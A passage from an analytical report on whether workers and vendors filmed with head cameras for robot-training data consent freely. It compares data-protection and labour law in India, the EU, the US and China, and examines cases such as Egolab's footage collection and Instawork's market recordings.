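An employer can allow filming on its premises, but it cannot consent on behalf of the people being filmed. Some collectors still treat the factory's permission as enough. In a June 2026 Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, collectors said they got permission from factory management and paid the businesses. Workers reported no extra pay and often did not know that the recordings might be sold.

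According to Kava, Instawork's representatives told vendors in Bengaluru's New Thippasandra market that the footage would train robots, and several vendors also heard that the robots might eventually do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor who owns a shop in the market, said this didn't feel okay, but she was getting paid. The rate was 300 rupees an hour when she agreed. Within days it fell to 200 for most vendors, and some heard of a rate of 100. Nagraj, a grocer, had worked five days but been paid for two.

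Instawork told Kava that contributors review the rate before accepting an engagement and can withdraw and request deletion. The vendors Kava met had signed nothing, had no warning of the pay cut and had never heard of the deletion process. Nagraj and Sushmitha can make little use of a right to withdraw that the company has not explained to them.

On paper, RoboCap-10k has the best consent protocol of these cases, with signed forms, voluntary participation and extra pay. Hughes and colleagues add that nobody uses the footage to evaluate individual workers, that the hats record no sound, and that the published data never name the site, the employer or the participant. Each of these points addresses a complaint from the Pearl workers. But Hughes and colleagues work for the two companies that made the dataset, and their one short paragraph on the protocol does not give the wording of the form,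 the amount of the extra pay or the number of people who declined.

The wording of the consent form matters because the companies published the footage under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. A worker who agreed to "robot research" may not have understood that. The form could not have named the eventual users, so it would have needed to explain that anyone could use the footage.

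The table scores each case on the five parts. The first four columns are based on what workers and managers told reporters. "Claimed" in the last column means the only evidence is the statement by Hughes and colleagues.

| Part of consent | Pearl Global | Pearl Apparel | Karur | Bengaluru market | RoboCap-10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No: workers heard "monitoring" or "training" | No: workers heard conflicting reasons | No: nobody explained the purpose | Mostly: robots and the risk to jobs, but not the pay cuts | Claimed |
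| Understanding | No: many learned about robots from online comments | Partly: some worked it out themselves | No: Kirubakaran learned from a reporter | Mostly | Not known |
| Voluntariness | No | No: a supervisor insisted | No: an instruction | Mostly: vendors could decline | Claimed |
| Specific scope | No | No | No | Partly: robot training, but no named buyers | Not known |
| Freedom to withdraw | No: workers switched cameras off themselves | No: workers took cameras off and a supervisor objected | Not known | Partly: vendors could stop but did not know about deletion | Not known |

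The Pearl Apparel column shows why information and understanding need separate rows. Some workers there understood the purpose better than their managers did, but only because they had opened the cameras and drawn their own conclusions, so their understanding does not count in Egolab's favor.

### Why regulators doubt an employee's consent

Instawork could easily improve the partial scores in Bengaluru by giving workers a written form with a fixed rate and a phone number for requesting deletion. Valid consent is harder to get from factory employees. European regulators believe that consent is rarely valid when an employer asks for it, even with a perfect form.

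The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, set out this view in its Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work. The Board repeated it in the 2020 guidelines. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent is free only if the person can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it.
2. An employee depends on her employer for her wages, her shifts and her prospects.
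3. She will therefore usually fear that refusing could cost her something, even if nobody threatens her.
4. The employer cannot remove that fear with a promise, because she has no way to check whether a bad shift next month is a punishment.
5. So her consent is usually not free, and the employer needs another legal basis.

The fourth step is only implicit in the regulators' texts, but the argument depends on it. Without that step, an employer could solve the problem by adding "refusal will have no consequences" to the consent form.

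The first premise is the law. The second is true of most employees, though more so of Kirubakaran than of a specialist whom three rival firms want to hire. The argument depends mainly on the third, which is a claim about how people feel and behave. The Pearl workers defied their supervisors for days, but mostly quietly, by switching cameras off or "forgetting" to put them back on, and the supervisors kept insisting. The workers would have had little reason to hide their refusal if they had felt free to refuse, so their defiance doesn't count against the third premise.

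An employee's dependence on the employer also affects agreements to overtime, to a transfer or to the job itself. Those agreements are not considered void for that reason, but legislators do not rely on them alone. They set minimum wages and maximum hours because they expect employees to accept bad terms. Regulators apply the same logic to workers' data. The employer may still use the data, but must justify the use on grounds other than the employee's consent.

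The text of the GDPR gives employers a better argument. The European Commission's 2012 draft gave employment as an example of dependence that undermines consent, but the final recital 43 does not mention it. Recital 155 allows national laws and collective agreements to set conditions for employees' consent, which would make no sense if such consent were always invalid. The regulators accept that it can be valid, and describe their position as a strong presumption against validity, with exceptions.

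The Board gives an example of an exception close to this subject. A film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the staff who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building until filming ends. The staff can consent freely because refusing does not disadvantage them.

A factory could copy this by letting a machinist decline the hat and go on sewing. But if her neighbours accept, their cameras will film her as a bystander. In the Board's example, employees who refuse are not filmed. On a crowded sewing line, the factory could ensure this only by seating them apart, which would also show every supervisor who had refused.

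### Paid offers and self-employed recorders

Suppose an employer offers a machinist extra money to wear a camera, and she can refuse. On the strictest reading of the Working Party's opinion, her consent would still be invalid, because the opinion allowed consent only where neither accepting nor refusing has any consequences, and a bonus is a consequence. The Board's later guidelines rule out only adverse consequences, and elsewhere they accept that incentives are compatible with consent if the controller can show that the choice was still free.

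Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes further in the employer's favour by treating a legal or economic advantage for the employee as a sign that the consent may be free. Abraha (2024), in *Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights*, is generally sceptical of employee consent, but says unions might accept it under conditions such as a clear legal or economic advantage, provided that workers can opt out without negative consequences.

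This seems the better view, because a machinist who forgoes the bonus is left where she was before the offer and so isn't punished. The offer becomes a problem when the employer quietly changes that starting point, for example by giving the best shifts to people who wear the camera or by counting on the supplement when it sets next year's wage. The near-universal take-up in the Chinese garment factory that 易 describes doesn't by itself show whether the offer was attractive or nobody wanted to be the one who refused.

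An employer that earns money or gets reports for every worker on camera also has a reason to press reluctant workers. At Pearl Apparel, managers phoned the floor because a camera on the table would spoil the productivity analysis. The employer has much less reason to press workers if the collector pays them directly and never tells the factory who declined. To show that workers can refuse, a collector could publish the share who refused and the share who later stopped. If nobody declines in hundreds of workplaces, the choice is probably not free.

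The argument also applies to collectors who aren't the wearer's employer if they reach her through that employer, as RoboCap-10k's collectors did. The person who hands over the hat may be a stranger, but the worker knows that her employer has signed the agreement. Collectors who found wearers independently could convincingly say they have no power over the people they record. RoboCap-10k includes footage from Spain and the United Kingdom, where the GDPR or its British counterpart applies, so the companies' forms are open to the regulators' objection there.

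The argument mostly doesn't apply to someone like Sushmitha, because she owns her shop. If she turns Instawork down, she carries on as before. Instawork doesn't control her shifts and can't dismiss her, so the second premise is false in her case. The argument could partly apply to a recorder who came to depend on the platform, for example by giving up other work to film chores for Micro1.

Clifton Rosario, a national vice-president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, told Kava that the vendors' agreement doesn't make the arrangement legitimate. He cites Article 23 of the Indian constitution, which bans forced labour, and a 1982 Supreme Court judgment that counted poverty as a kind of force. He says vendors who face rising prices and the threat of eviction will accept a hundred rupees from anyone.

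Faden and Beauchamp would not call this coercion, since in their account only another person's deliberate threat can coerce. *People's Union for Democratic Rights v. Union of India* is also a poor fit, because it concerned construction workers who received less than the minimum wage. A vendor on 200 rupees an hour, who was also minding a shop, earned about twice what Kumar, the Pearl Global tailor, made after his April pay rise (18,500 rupees a month, or roughly 89 an hour). An offer that gives a poor person another option may still pay too little, but that is an objection to the pay rather than to the worker's consent.

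Rosario's other question, whether there was full disclosure, is stronger. Sushmitha agreed to 300 rupees an hour but got less, so her original consent was to different terms.

Consent may be the wrong legal basis for some recordings. Instawork's salaried staff in the Bengaluru "Airbnb / Kitchen Setup" only perform tasks on camera, so their contract could justify the recording under the GDPR. A collector who films a garment worker can't rely on her contract in the same way, because she can sew without a camera. If her consent is also invalid, the collector is left with its legitimate interests, a basis that Abraha calls legally ambiguous and advises unions to keep employers from using.

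### Rights that workers may not waive

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, took a firmer position on signed forms long before the GDPR. Under its 1997 code of practice on the protection of workers' personal data, workers may not waive their privacy rights. The reasoning is similar to the regulators'. People who need a job will sign almost anything, so a right they can sign away gives them little protection.

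The code's ban on waivers seems to leave room for some releases for footage, because the code also provides for consent. An employer should not pass workers' data to others for commercial purposes without their explicit and informed consent. If a worker signs an authorisation, it should be in plain language and specify who will get which data, for what purpose and for how long. The two provisions are consistent if a waiver means giving up the right itself, while consent means using the right to permit one particular thing. On that reading, a machinist uses her right when she lets a named collector sell forty hours of footage for robot training until 2028, but comes close to giving it up if she signs a release for all uses by anyone forever.

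On this reading, the open licence of RoboCap-10k is hard to reconcile with the code. A consent form that allows publication to anyone, for any purpose and with no end date, can be honest, but it cannot specify recipients or a period as the code expects. Egolab's practice at the Pearl factories falls far short of the code because workers' recordings were sold without their informed consent.

The ILO code is non-binding guidance for legislation, collective agreements and company policies, and no worker can sue under it. Buyers of footage can use it mainly to check whether a worker who signs the release is permitting a described use or giving up any say in how the footage is used.

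### Consent under Indian law, and when it starts

India's DPDP Act sets a standard for consent that looks as strict as Europe's. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action. It covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The controller must prove that it gave a proper notice and obtained consent. Under the 2025 rules, the notice must make sense on its own and itemise the data and the purpose. People must be able to read it in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The choice of language would matter at Pearl Global, where most of the workers Scroll met came from villages in Bihar and West Bengal.

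The Act also contains a limited version of the ILO's rule, since any part of a consent that infringes the Act is invalid. The Act's example is a customer who signs away the right to complain to the Data Protection Board of India, the new regulator.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not mention an imbalance of power, which is the point that matters most to employees. A person may withdraw consent as easily as she gave it, but she must bear the consequences. Parliament probably had in mind a shopper who loses a service, and it isn't clear how the rule would work for a machinist whose supervisor resents her decision. The Act also allows employers to use data for "the purposes of employment" without consent. Selling footage to a robot developer is hard to fit under that heading, but employers will probably argue that it does.

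These consent rules do not apply yet. *Technology and Data Protection Quarterly Milestones (October-December 2025)*, by Jayaram, De and Govindan (2026), describes how the government is bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions creating the Board took effect in November 2025. Those on consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent, took effect on 13 November 2026. Controllers' main duties, including notice and consent, begin on 13 May 2027.

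In January 2026, the ministry in charge proposed to large technology firms that certain provisions apply immediately, according to Takshashila Institution's *MeitY considers reducing DPDPA compliance timelines* (2026). The provisions Takshashila lists concern government requests for information, transfers abroad and some exemptions, not consent. In September, Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (2026) still gave 13 May 2027 as the date for the main rules. In October, an order clarified how to obtain consent for children and people with disabilities, as well as the duty to carry out audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

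The ministry opened a portal for consent managers on 14 November, and the Data Protection Board of India is supposed to assess the applications, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). But on that date the Board still had no chairperson or members, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Once the Board is working, it will be able to impose penalties of up to 500 million rupees for breaches such as missing consent, according to the scale published by India's Press Information Bureau.

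Until May 2027, Indian workers have to rely on older law. The 2011 data security rules require written consent only for sensitive data, which does not include ordinary footage of sewing. They also require a company that collects information directly from a person to make sure she knows the purpose and the intended recipients, which Egolab failed to do. But the ministry clarified later in 2011 that the rules protect only people who supply sensitive data, so this duty probably doesn't help the Pearl workers either.

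The Indian Contract Act of 1872 is more promising in principle. Under the Act, consent is not free if misrepresentation or undue influence produced it, and the Act presumes that a person with authority over another is in a position to dominate her will. A worker who signed a release after a manager told her the camera would bring in more orders could ask a court to set the release aside. The Pearl workers, however, say they never signed or agreed to anything, which would leave them no contract to cancel.

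Shruti Narayan, a technology lawyer in New Delhi, told The India Forum that companies are collecting data from a captive workforce in a "regulatory vacuum". That is only a slight exaggeration, but the new rules will also apply to footage the companies already have. A company that obtained consent before the rules begin may keep using the data after May 2027, but it must send each worker a proper notice as soon as reasonably practicable and stop using her data if she withdraws consent. A company that never obtained consent would have to rely on one of the Act's few other grounds, or stop using in India any footage that can still identify the workers.

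The Act covers processing outside India only when it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. Build AI has an Indian company in Bengaluru, but its founders are in San Francisco. If the Pearl footage is on a server there, training a robot on it in 2027 would probably not violate the Act.

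## When an employer may film its workers

An employer that cannot rely on its workers' consent may still be able to film them for its own purposes. Factories have kept cameras over doors and machines for decades, and workers rarely sign a consent form for them. Suppose a manager tells a tailor to wear a head camera with a microphone for an eight-hour shift, to prevent accidents, catch thieves or measure output, and the footage stays inside the company. This order would probably be unlawful in the European Union. In most of the United States the filming would be lawful, and the sound recording would be the employer's main legal risk.

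### Why a worn camera intrudes more than a fixed one

A ceiling camera films a fixed place, so a worker leaves its view when she goes to the toilet, takes a phone call in the corridor or eats lunch with friends. A head camera goes with her unless she takes it off, as some Pearl Apparel workers did when they went to the toilet.

A head camera also films from much closer than a ceiling camera. It shows what the worker is looking at, including a message on her phone, and its microphone picks up remarks that one on the ceiling would miss. At 30 frames a second, an eight-hour shift produces 864,000 frames. If software then locates 21 points on each hand in every frame, as it does for RoboCap-10k, the employer has the positions of about 36 million points for one worker's shift.

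Her colleagues are worse off too. A camera by the door films them for a few seconds, while a head camera films whoever sits opposite for most of the shift. If everyone on the line wears one, each tailor appears in her neighbours' recordings as well as her own.

An employer can't use a worn camera to film a worker secretly, which is an advantage for her, though she also can't forget that the camera is there. Secrecy weighs heavily against employers in European law.

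### The legitimate-interest test

Under the GDPR, an employer may film workers and use the footage without their consent if it has a real and legitimate interest, the filming is necessary for that interest, and the workers' own interests and rights do not override it.

The leading case on legitimate interest in using cameras is *TK v Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), which concerned the shared parts of an apartment block in Bucharest. The Court of Justice held that the interest must exist at the time of filming and can't be hypothetical. The residents' association met this requirement because burglars and vandals had already struck the building. A factory with a record of needle injuries or missing fabric would also meet it, but one that wanted footage in case it proved useful later would not.

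The tailor's manager would have difficulty proving necessity, which means showing that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The residents in Bucharest had already tried an entry system with magnetic cards, and the thefts had continued. But the manager could fit a guard on the needle, put a fixed camera at the exit, and measure output by counting finished garments, as clothing factories already do. A European regulator would ask, as one Pearl Global worker did, why the cameras already in the building weren't enough.

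The microphone is even harder to defend. The European Data Protection Board's 2019 guidelines on video devices tell operators to switch off functions they don't need, and give audio recording as an example. The tailor's conversations have nothing to do with needle injuries or output. Recording them might help catch a thief, but only if the manager already had some reason to suspect her or the people she talks to.

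Filming that passes the necessity test can still be unlawful if the worker's interests outweigh the employer's. Under the preamble to the GDPR, the balance depends partly on what the person could reasonably expect, and according to the Board's guidelines, employees mostly do not expect their employer to monitor them at work. It also depends on how long the filming lasts, how many people watch it and how it affects the worker. The tailor also has a right to object, after which the employer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Because the monitoring is so systematic, the employer would normally have to assess the risks in writing before it started, and in some countries it would need the works council's agreement.

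### Bărbulescu and López Ribalda

The European Court of Human Rights has also developed a more detailed list of factors to weigh. The court is separate from the EU and enforces the right to respect for private life in 46 countries.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for more than a week, then confronted him with 45 pages of them, including intimate messages to his fiancée. It dismissed him for private use of company equipment, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that those courts had failed to protect his privacy. It held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

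The judges listed six factors that national courts should consider, and two years later they applied the same factors to cameras. The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found monthly stock losses of up to about €25,000. In June 2009 the company installed visible cameras at the entrances and hidden ones at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days it had footage of cashiers stealing or helping others to steal, and it dismissed 14 employees. Five of them took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the judges ruled against them by 14 votes to 3. The table compares their findings with the tailor's situation.

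| Factor | Spanish supermarket | Tailor with a head camera |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff knew about the visible cameras only | She knows about the camera but may not know its purpose |
| Extent of the monitoring | Ten days, at tills open to the public | Eight hours a day, wherever she goes, with sound |
| Legitimate reason | Reasonable suspicion of serious theft, backed by recorded losses | A general interest in safety, theft or output |
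| Less intrusive methods | None that would have caught the thieves | Fixed cameras, needle guards, counting garments |
| Consequences | Dismissal, for the thefts that the cameras were there to find | Unclear until the manager says how the footage will affect pay or discipline |
| Safeguards | A union representative saw the footage, and staff could complain to the data protection agency | None, unless the employer creates them |

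The judges in the Spanish case accepted covert filming because the suspicion of theft was reasonable, the misconduct was serious and the losses were large. They said that the slightest suspicion would not justify it, so the ruling does not give employers general permission to use hidden cameras. They were also deciding whether the Spanish courts had struck a fair balance, and left the missing notice to Spain's data protection agency.

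The judgment's most useful point for the tailor is that a worker's expectation of privacy depends on where she is. The judges thought it was very high in toilets and cloakrooms, high in a closed office, and much lower where colleagues or customers can see her. A fixed camera stays in one place, but a head camera goes through most of these places in a day, so an employer can't defend it by describing only the sewing floor.

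### Amazon's warehouse scanners

The best-known European decision on measuring output concerns handheld scanners, not worn cameras. Amazon's French warehouses give each worker a scanner that records every item they store, pick or pack. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, fined the company €32 million in December 2023 and explained why in *Employee monitoring* (2024). Amazon turned the scans into indicators of each worker's quality, speed and inactivity, and kept all of them for 31 days. It used 43 indicators for quality alone, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

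CNIL accepted that Amazon needs to track its goods closely, but found three of the indicators unlawful. The "stow machine gun" flagged an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. CNIL objected that a worker might have to justify every pause, however short. Amazon defended the "stow machine gun" and "idle time" indicators as ways to support employees and serve customers.

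Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found the indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). According to the trade publication PPC Land, the court found that the speed indicator imposed no pace on anyone, that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses, and that the latency indicator covered only the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower reading than the regulator's.

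The judges agreed with the regulator about storage. Amazon could not show why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, which they called serious negligence. The company had not contested several other breaches, two of which concerned its ordinary security cameras. It had given staff and visitors incomplete information about the cameras, and several people viewed the footage through one shared account with a weak password.

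A collector might quote the ruling to a factory owner, but it helps employers who measure a few specific things. The indicators survived largely because each one registered only something unusual, such as a ten-minute gap, whereas the tailor's camera records every pause, glance and remark, whether or not anything is wrong. If a month was too long to keep Amazon's numbers, an employer would struggle to justify keeping video that long. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, operators should give a stronger justification for keeping footage longer than 72 hours.

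A smaller French case is closer to the tailor's. In December 2024 the same regulator fined a property company €40,000 for continuously filming its staff, with sound, in a workspace that they also used for breaks. The company wanted to prevent theft, as the tailor's manager might. The cameras were fixed to the building rather than worn, but the regulator still found no exceptional circumstances to justify constant filming.

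### Telling people that they are on camera

Even an employer with a good reason to film has to tell people about it. Stockholm's public transport company gave its ticket inspectors body cameras from December 2018, and the dispute that followed established when people must be told. The company wanted to prevent threats, document incidents and make sure it fined the right person, according to the compliance site Conformally. The cameras recorded video and sound throughout each shift (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026) and overwrote the recording after one minute unless the inspector saved it (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026).

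Sweden's privacy regulator fined the company 16 million kronor, about €1.6 million, in June 2021. The regulator objected, among other things, that a camera running all shift could film everyone who walked past the inspector and that the company had not given passengers enough information.

The company replied that it had collected the passengers' data indirectly, arguing that passengers who merely walk into view have not provided anything. Under the GDPR, a controller that collects data directly from someone must inform them at that moment. If it gets the data from another source, it usually has up to a month and can rely on more exceptions.

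The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 18 December 2025 that observing a person counts as collecting data directly from her, even if she does nothing and doesn't know about it (*GDPR*, 2025). The rules for indirect collection apply to controllers who get the data from somebody else. The court allowed controllers to provide the required information in layers, with the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The full information includes who the controller is, why it is filming, who will receive the recordings and how long it will keep them.

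The tailor's colleagues and any visitors to the sewing floor are in the same position as the passengers in Stockholm. The same reasoning must also protect the tailor, because the camera records her hands and voice. Her employer therefore has to inform everyone by the time the cameras start, and a sign that mentions only "quality monitoring" would be inadequate if the footage were also going to a robot developer. The developer would be collecting the data indirectly, so the later deadline would apply to it.

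### Weak privacy at work in the United States

In the United States, no general federal law limits filming at work, and courts seldom find that workers have much expectation of privacy in a shared workspace. In *Vega-Rodriguez v. Puerto Rico Telephone Co.* (1997), a federal appeals court held that employees could not reasonably expect privacy from cameras that filmed their open work area day and night, when the employer had disclosed the cameras and they recorded no sound. The tailor knows about her camera, so the ruling helps her only because the camera also records sound. She usually has no legal right to refuse the camera, and in most states a private employer may dismiss her if she does.

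A few states at least require notice. Connecticut's law covers collecting information about employees' activities on the employer's premises by any means other than direct observation, including cameras. The tailor's employer would have to tell her in writing beforehand what kinds of monitoring it uses, which it can do by posting a notice in a conspicuous place. Another Connecticut provision bans recording in rest rooms, locker rooms and lounges, so she would have to leave the camera behind on her breaks. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires employers to give new employees a written notice, which they must acknowledge. But it covers only telephone calls, email and internet use, so an employer there can give the tailor a head camera without this notice.

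Sound carries more legal risk than video. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant in a conversation can consent to its recording. If the tailor accepts the microphone, she can consent to the recording of her own conversations, but not of one between two colleagues behind her. The Act protects their conversation only if they could reasonably expect that nobody was intercepting it, so a clear sign saying that sound is being recorded would weaken their claim.

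California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before it is recorded, and people can sue for $5,000 per violation. *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999) weakens the argument that talk on an open sewing floor isn't confidential because others can overhear it. A television reporter had taken a job at a telephone psychic service and recorded her co-workers with a camera hidden in her hat and a microphone under her clothes. California's Supreme Court held that a worker can reasonably expect that a reporter won't secretly record him, even if his colleagues can hear what he says. That case involved a journalist's undercover recording, whereas the tailor's colleagues can see her camera, though they may not know that it has a microphone.

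### California's privacy act and the 2026 bills

California is also the only state whose general privacy act gives employees full rights, in effect since January 2023. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, larger businesses must tell a worker, at or before the time of collection, what they are collecting, why, how long they will keep it and whether they sell it. She can request a copy, request deletion within limits, and opt out of a sale. She can also limit the use of sensitive information, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted when examining a 2026 bill. The act gives the tailor a fair amount of control over the footage, but no right to refuse to be filmed.

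Unions tried to add to these rights in 2026 with nine bills on AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of them, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The bill that would have helped the tailor most did not reach him.

California's AB 1898 (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1898*, 2026) would have made employers give 90 days' written notice before they first used an AI surveillance tool, explaining its purpose, the categories of data it collected, how long the employer would store the data and whether it would sell them. The employer could not have started using the tool until the affected workers had signed to confirm that they understood. The Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill back on 14 May 2026. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the legislature has since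 ended its session, so the bill is dead.

Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September. Its definition of a workplace surveillance tool covers a head camera, since it includes any device that collects information on employees' actions by video or audio. But the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans only AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. It therefore doesn't prohibit an employer from filming the tailor's hands if the employer never analyses her mood. An earlier version would also have banned inferences from the way a person walks, which head-camera footage makes possible. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, which could add up if the authorities count each worker separately.

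Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely on the output of an automated system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person check the result against other evidence and must give the worker written notice. The worker can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. A Californian factory that dismissed the tailor over a low score in an efficiency report like Egolab's would have to follow these rules. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

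A fourth law, AB 1331, generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Of the four, a sewing factory is most likely to break this one by accident, because a worker could walk in still wearing her camera. The employer would need to make sure that she takes it off at the door.

### India

India has no law specifically about cameras at work. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and required the state to justify any interference as proportionate. A tailor in a government factory could rely on that right directly. The court has since suggested that people can enforce some fundamental rights against private parties too, but it is not clear how a tailor at a private garment company would do so.

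The DPDP Act, which applies from May 2027, does not require an employer to get consent to use personal data for the purposes of employment or to protect itself from loss or liability. Filming to prevent theft fits the second ground well, and filming to measure output probably fits the first. Neither ground requires the employer to weigh its interests against the worker's. The Act ties the duty to give notice, and the rights to see the data and have them erased, to consent. An employer that relies on the employment ground may therefore have to tell a worker less than one that asks for her permission. The Act still improves her position, because the employer must keep the footage secure and delete it when it no longer serves the purpose.

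Labour law may help her sooner. Four new labour codes replaced most of India's older employment statutes in November 2025. Under the Industrial Relations Code, an employer must give 21 days' notice before it changes certain conditions of service. The list of conditions includes new rules of discipline, though it does not mention cameras. A factory that punished tailors for taking the camera off would arguably have introduced such a rule. The code on occupational safety requires a workplace free from hazards likely to cause injury, which is relevant to batteries that heat up beside the wearer's temple. Neither argument is about privacy, and no court seems to have applied either one to a worn camera.

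### China

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, an employer may use personal information without consent where this is necessary for managing its staff and is done under workplace rules or a collective contract adopted lawfully. For rules that directly affect workers' interests, the Labour Contract Law requires the employer to discuss them with the workers' congress or the whole staff, consult the union or workers' representatives, and publish the result. An employer that hands out cameras without such rules or a collective contract can't use this exception and would need the workers' consent.

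An employer that has followed the procedure must still collect no more than the purpose requires and use the method that affects the person least. Continuous sound recording would be hard to defend on that standard. The Civil Code also forbids eavesdropping on other people's private activities, which could include recording a conversation between the tailor and her neighbour. If the software identified workers by their faces or hands, that information would count as sensitive, and the employer would normally need separate consent.

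Chinese judges have tolerated fixed cameras. In one Shenzhen case, an employer dismissed a woman surnamed Zhang after she opened umbrellas over her desk to block a ceiling camera. The courts in Guangdong upheld the dismissal because the camera protected people and property in a shared workplace and did not invade her privacy. That reasoning depends on the camera watching a shared room, so it gives much less support to an employer who requires a tailor to wear a camera on her head.

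## Using supervision footage to train robots

Suppose an employer has good legal grounds to film a tailor at work, and a collector then asks for the recordings. Supervision and robot training use the same video for different purposes. A supervisor wants to learn something about this tailor or this sewing line, such as why output drops at three o'clock, and has little use for the video afterwards. A collector wants as many hours of her hands as it can get, regardless of who she is or how hard she works, and sells the footage to strangers who may keep it for years. As Pasi points out, her shift then produces both garments and a dataset, which the collector sells in a separate market.

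### What Egolab offered factory owners

Egolab used the same footage for supervision and AI training. It invited manufacturers to help "lead global AI data revolution" and offered them free "AI-powered efficiency reports" in exchange for the footage, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, another reprint of the openDemocracy article. In other documents, Egolab described a business that packaged footage into datasets for AI companies, and claimed Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI among its customers. Scroll found a stated target of 100 million hours of footage from 100 million factory workers. Efficiency reports wouldn't require that much footage, so the footage appears to have been Egolab's product and the reports a way to get it.

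Scroll also saw a sample report, which Egolab said it had generated with AI. The report named a "best worker" and a "worst worker" according to how much of an eight-hour recording each had spent working. Egolab told the owner that the average worker was idle for 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees a day in lost output. It attributed 51% of the idle time, about 67 minutes per worker, to socialising, and said this was three times the level at "top factories". It also claimed that productivity fell by 35% after lunch, and recommended scheduling high-priority tasks for that time instead of letting workers "ease back in".

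These figures don't deserve much trust. In the same report, Egolab attributed 32% of idle time to talking with co-workers, so either "socialising" includes more than talking or the numbers conflict. A head camera can show that a machinist's hands are still, but often not whether she is slacking or waiting for the next bundle of cut cloth. Egolab was a few months old, so it can't have had many "top factories" to compare with. It also had a reason to find a lot of idle time, because a high figure makes the free report look more valuable. Neither Scroll nor The Wire describes a report that a factory actually received.

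### Purpose limitation

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, in Article 5, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Unless the person has consented to a new use or a specific law provides for it, the controller must assess whether that use is compatible under Article 6(4). Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, lists the five factors that the controller must at least consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

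The GDPR didn't cover the sewing floors near Delhi, but it would cover a garment factory in the EU that accepted Egolab's offer. The GDPR's compatibility test would not help the collector much, because it is meant for a controller that collects data for one purpose and later thinks of another. If the collector plans from the first day to sell the footage, that is an original purpose, and not telling the workers about it breaks the rule that purposes must be explicit. The factory owner is in a different position, because he may have wanted only the reports, or he may already have a year of old recordings when the collector contacts him.

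**The link between the purposes.** Although the owner could say that both uses aim at more efficient garment production, an efficiency report is supposed to help these workers waste less time, while a robot developer wants a machine that can do the work without them. The developer also has no use for the minutes that interest a supervisor most. The annotators of RoboCap-10k cut out walking and idle time, which are what Egolab's report counts.

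The **context** covers the relationship between the controller and the person, and what she could reasonably expect. A tailor expects her manager to check her output, but would be surprised to learn that a company in another country was selling the recording. In *Video devices & data protection* (2026), the European Data Protection Board warns against using security footage for "totally different and unexpected purposes", and gives employee monitoring as an example. If that is a misuse, selling monitoring footage must be a greater one. European regulators have also considered a hypothetical receptionist whose employer reviews footage from a security camera at the entrance and finds her chatting and smoking instead of answering the phone. They saw strong signs that this use was incompatible with the original purpose, even though the footage never left the company.

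The monitoring behind the efficiency report might itself be unlawful. Under the CNPD's *Principle of purpose*, employers generally may not use video surveillance to check whether staff are working or chatting with colleagues, which is roughly what the 51% figure measures. Under recital 50 of the GDPR, a controller should meet all the requirements for the original use before it considers whether a new use is compatible, so selling the video would not make unlawful monitoring lawful.

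**The nature of the data.** This factor favours the collector most, because silent video of hands sewing a seam is not legally sensitive. Sound is riskier because the GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal someone's health, religion or trade union membership, and a microphone on a sewing floor can pick up all of these. Pearl Global's workers were still wearing cameras with microphones in the days when they stopped work over wages.

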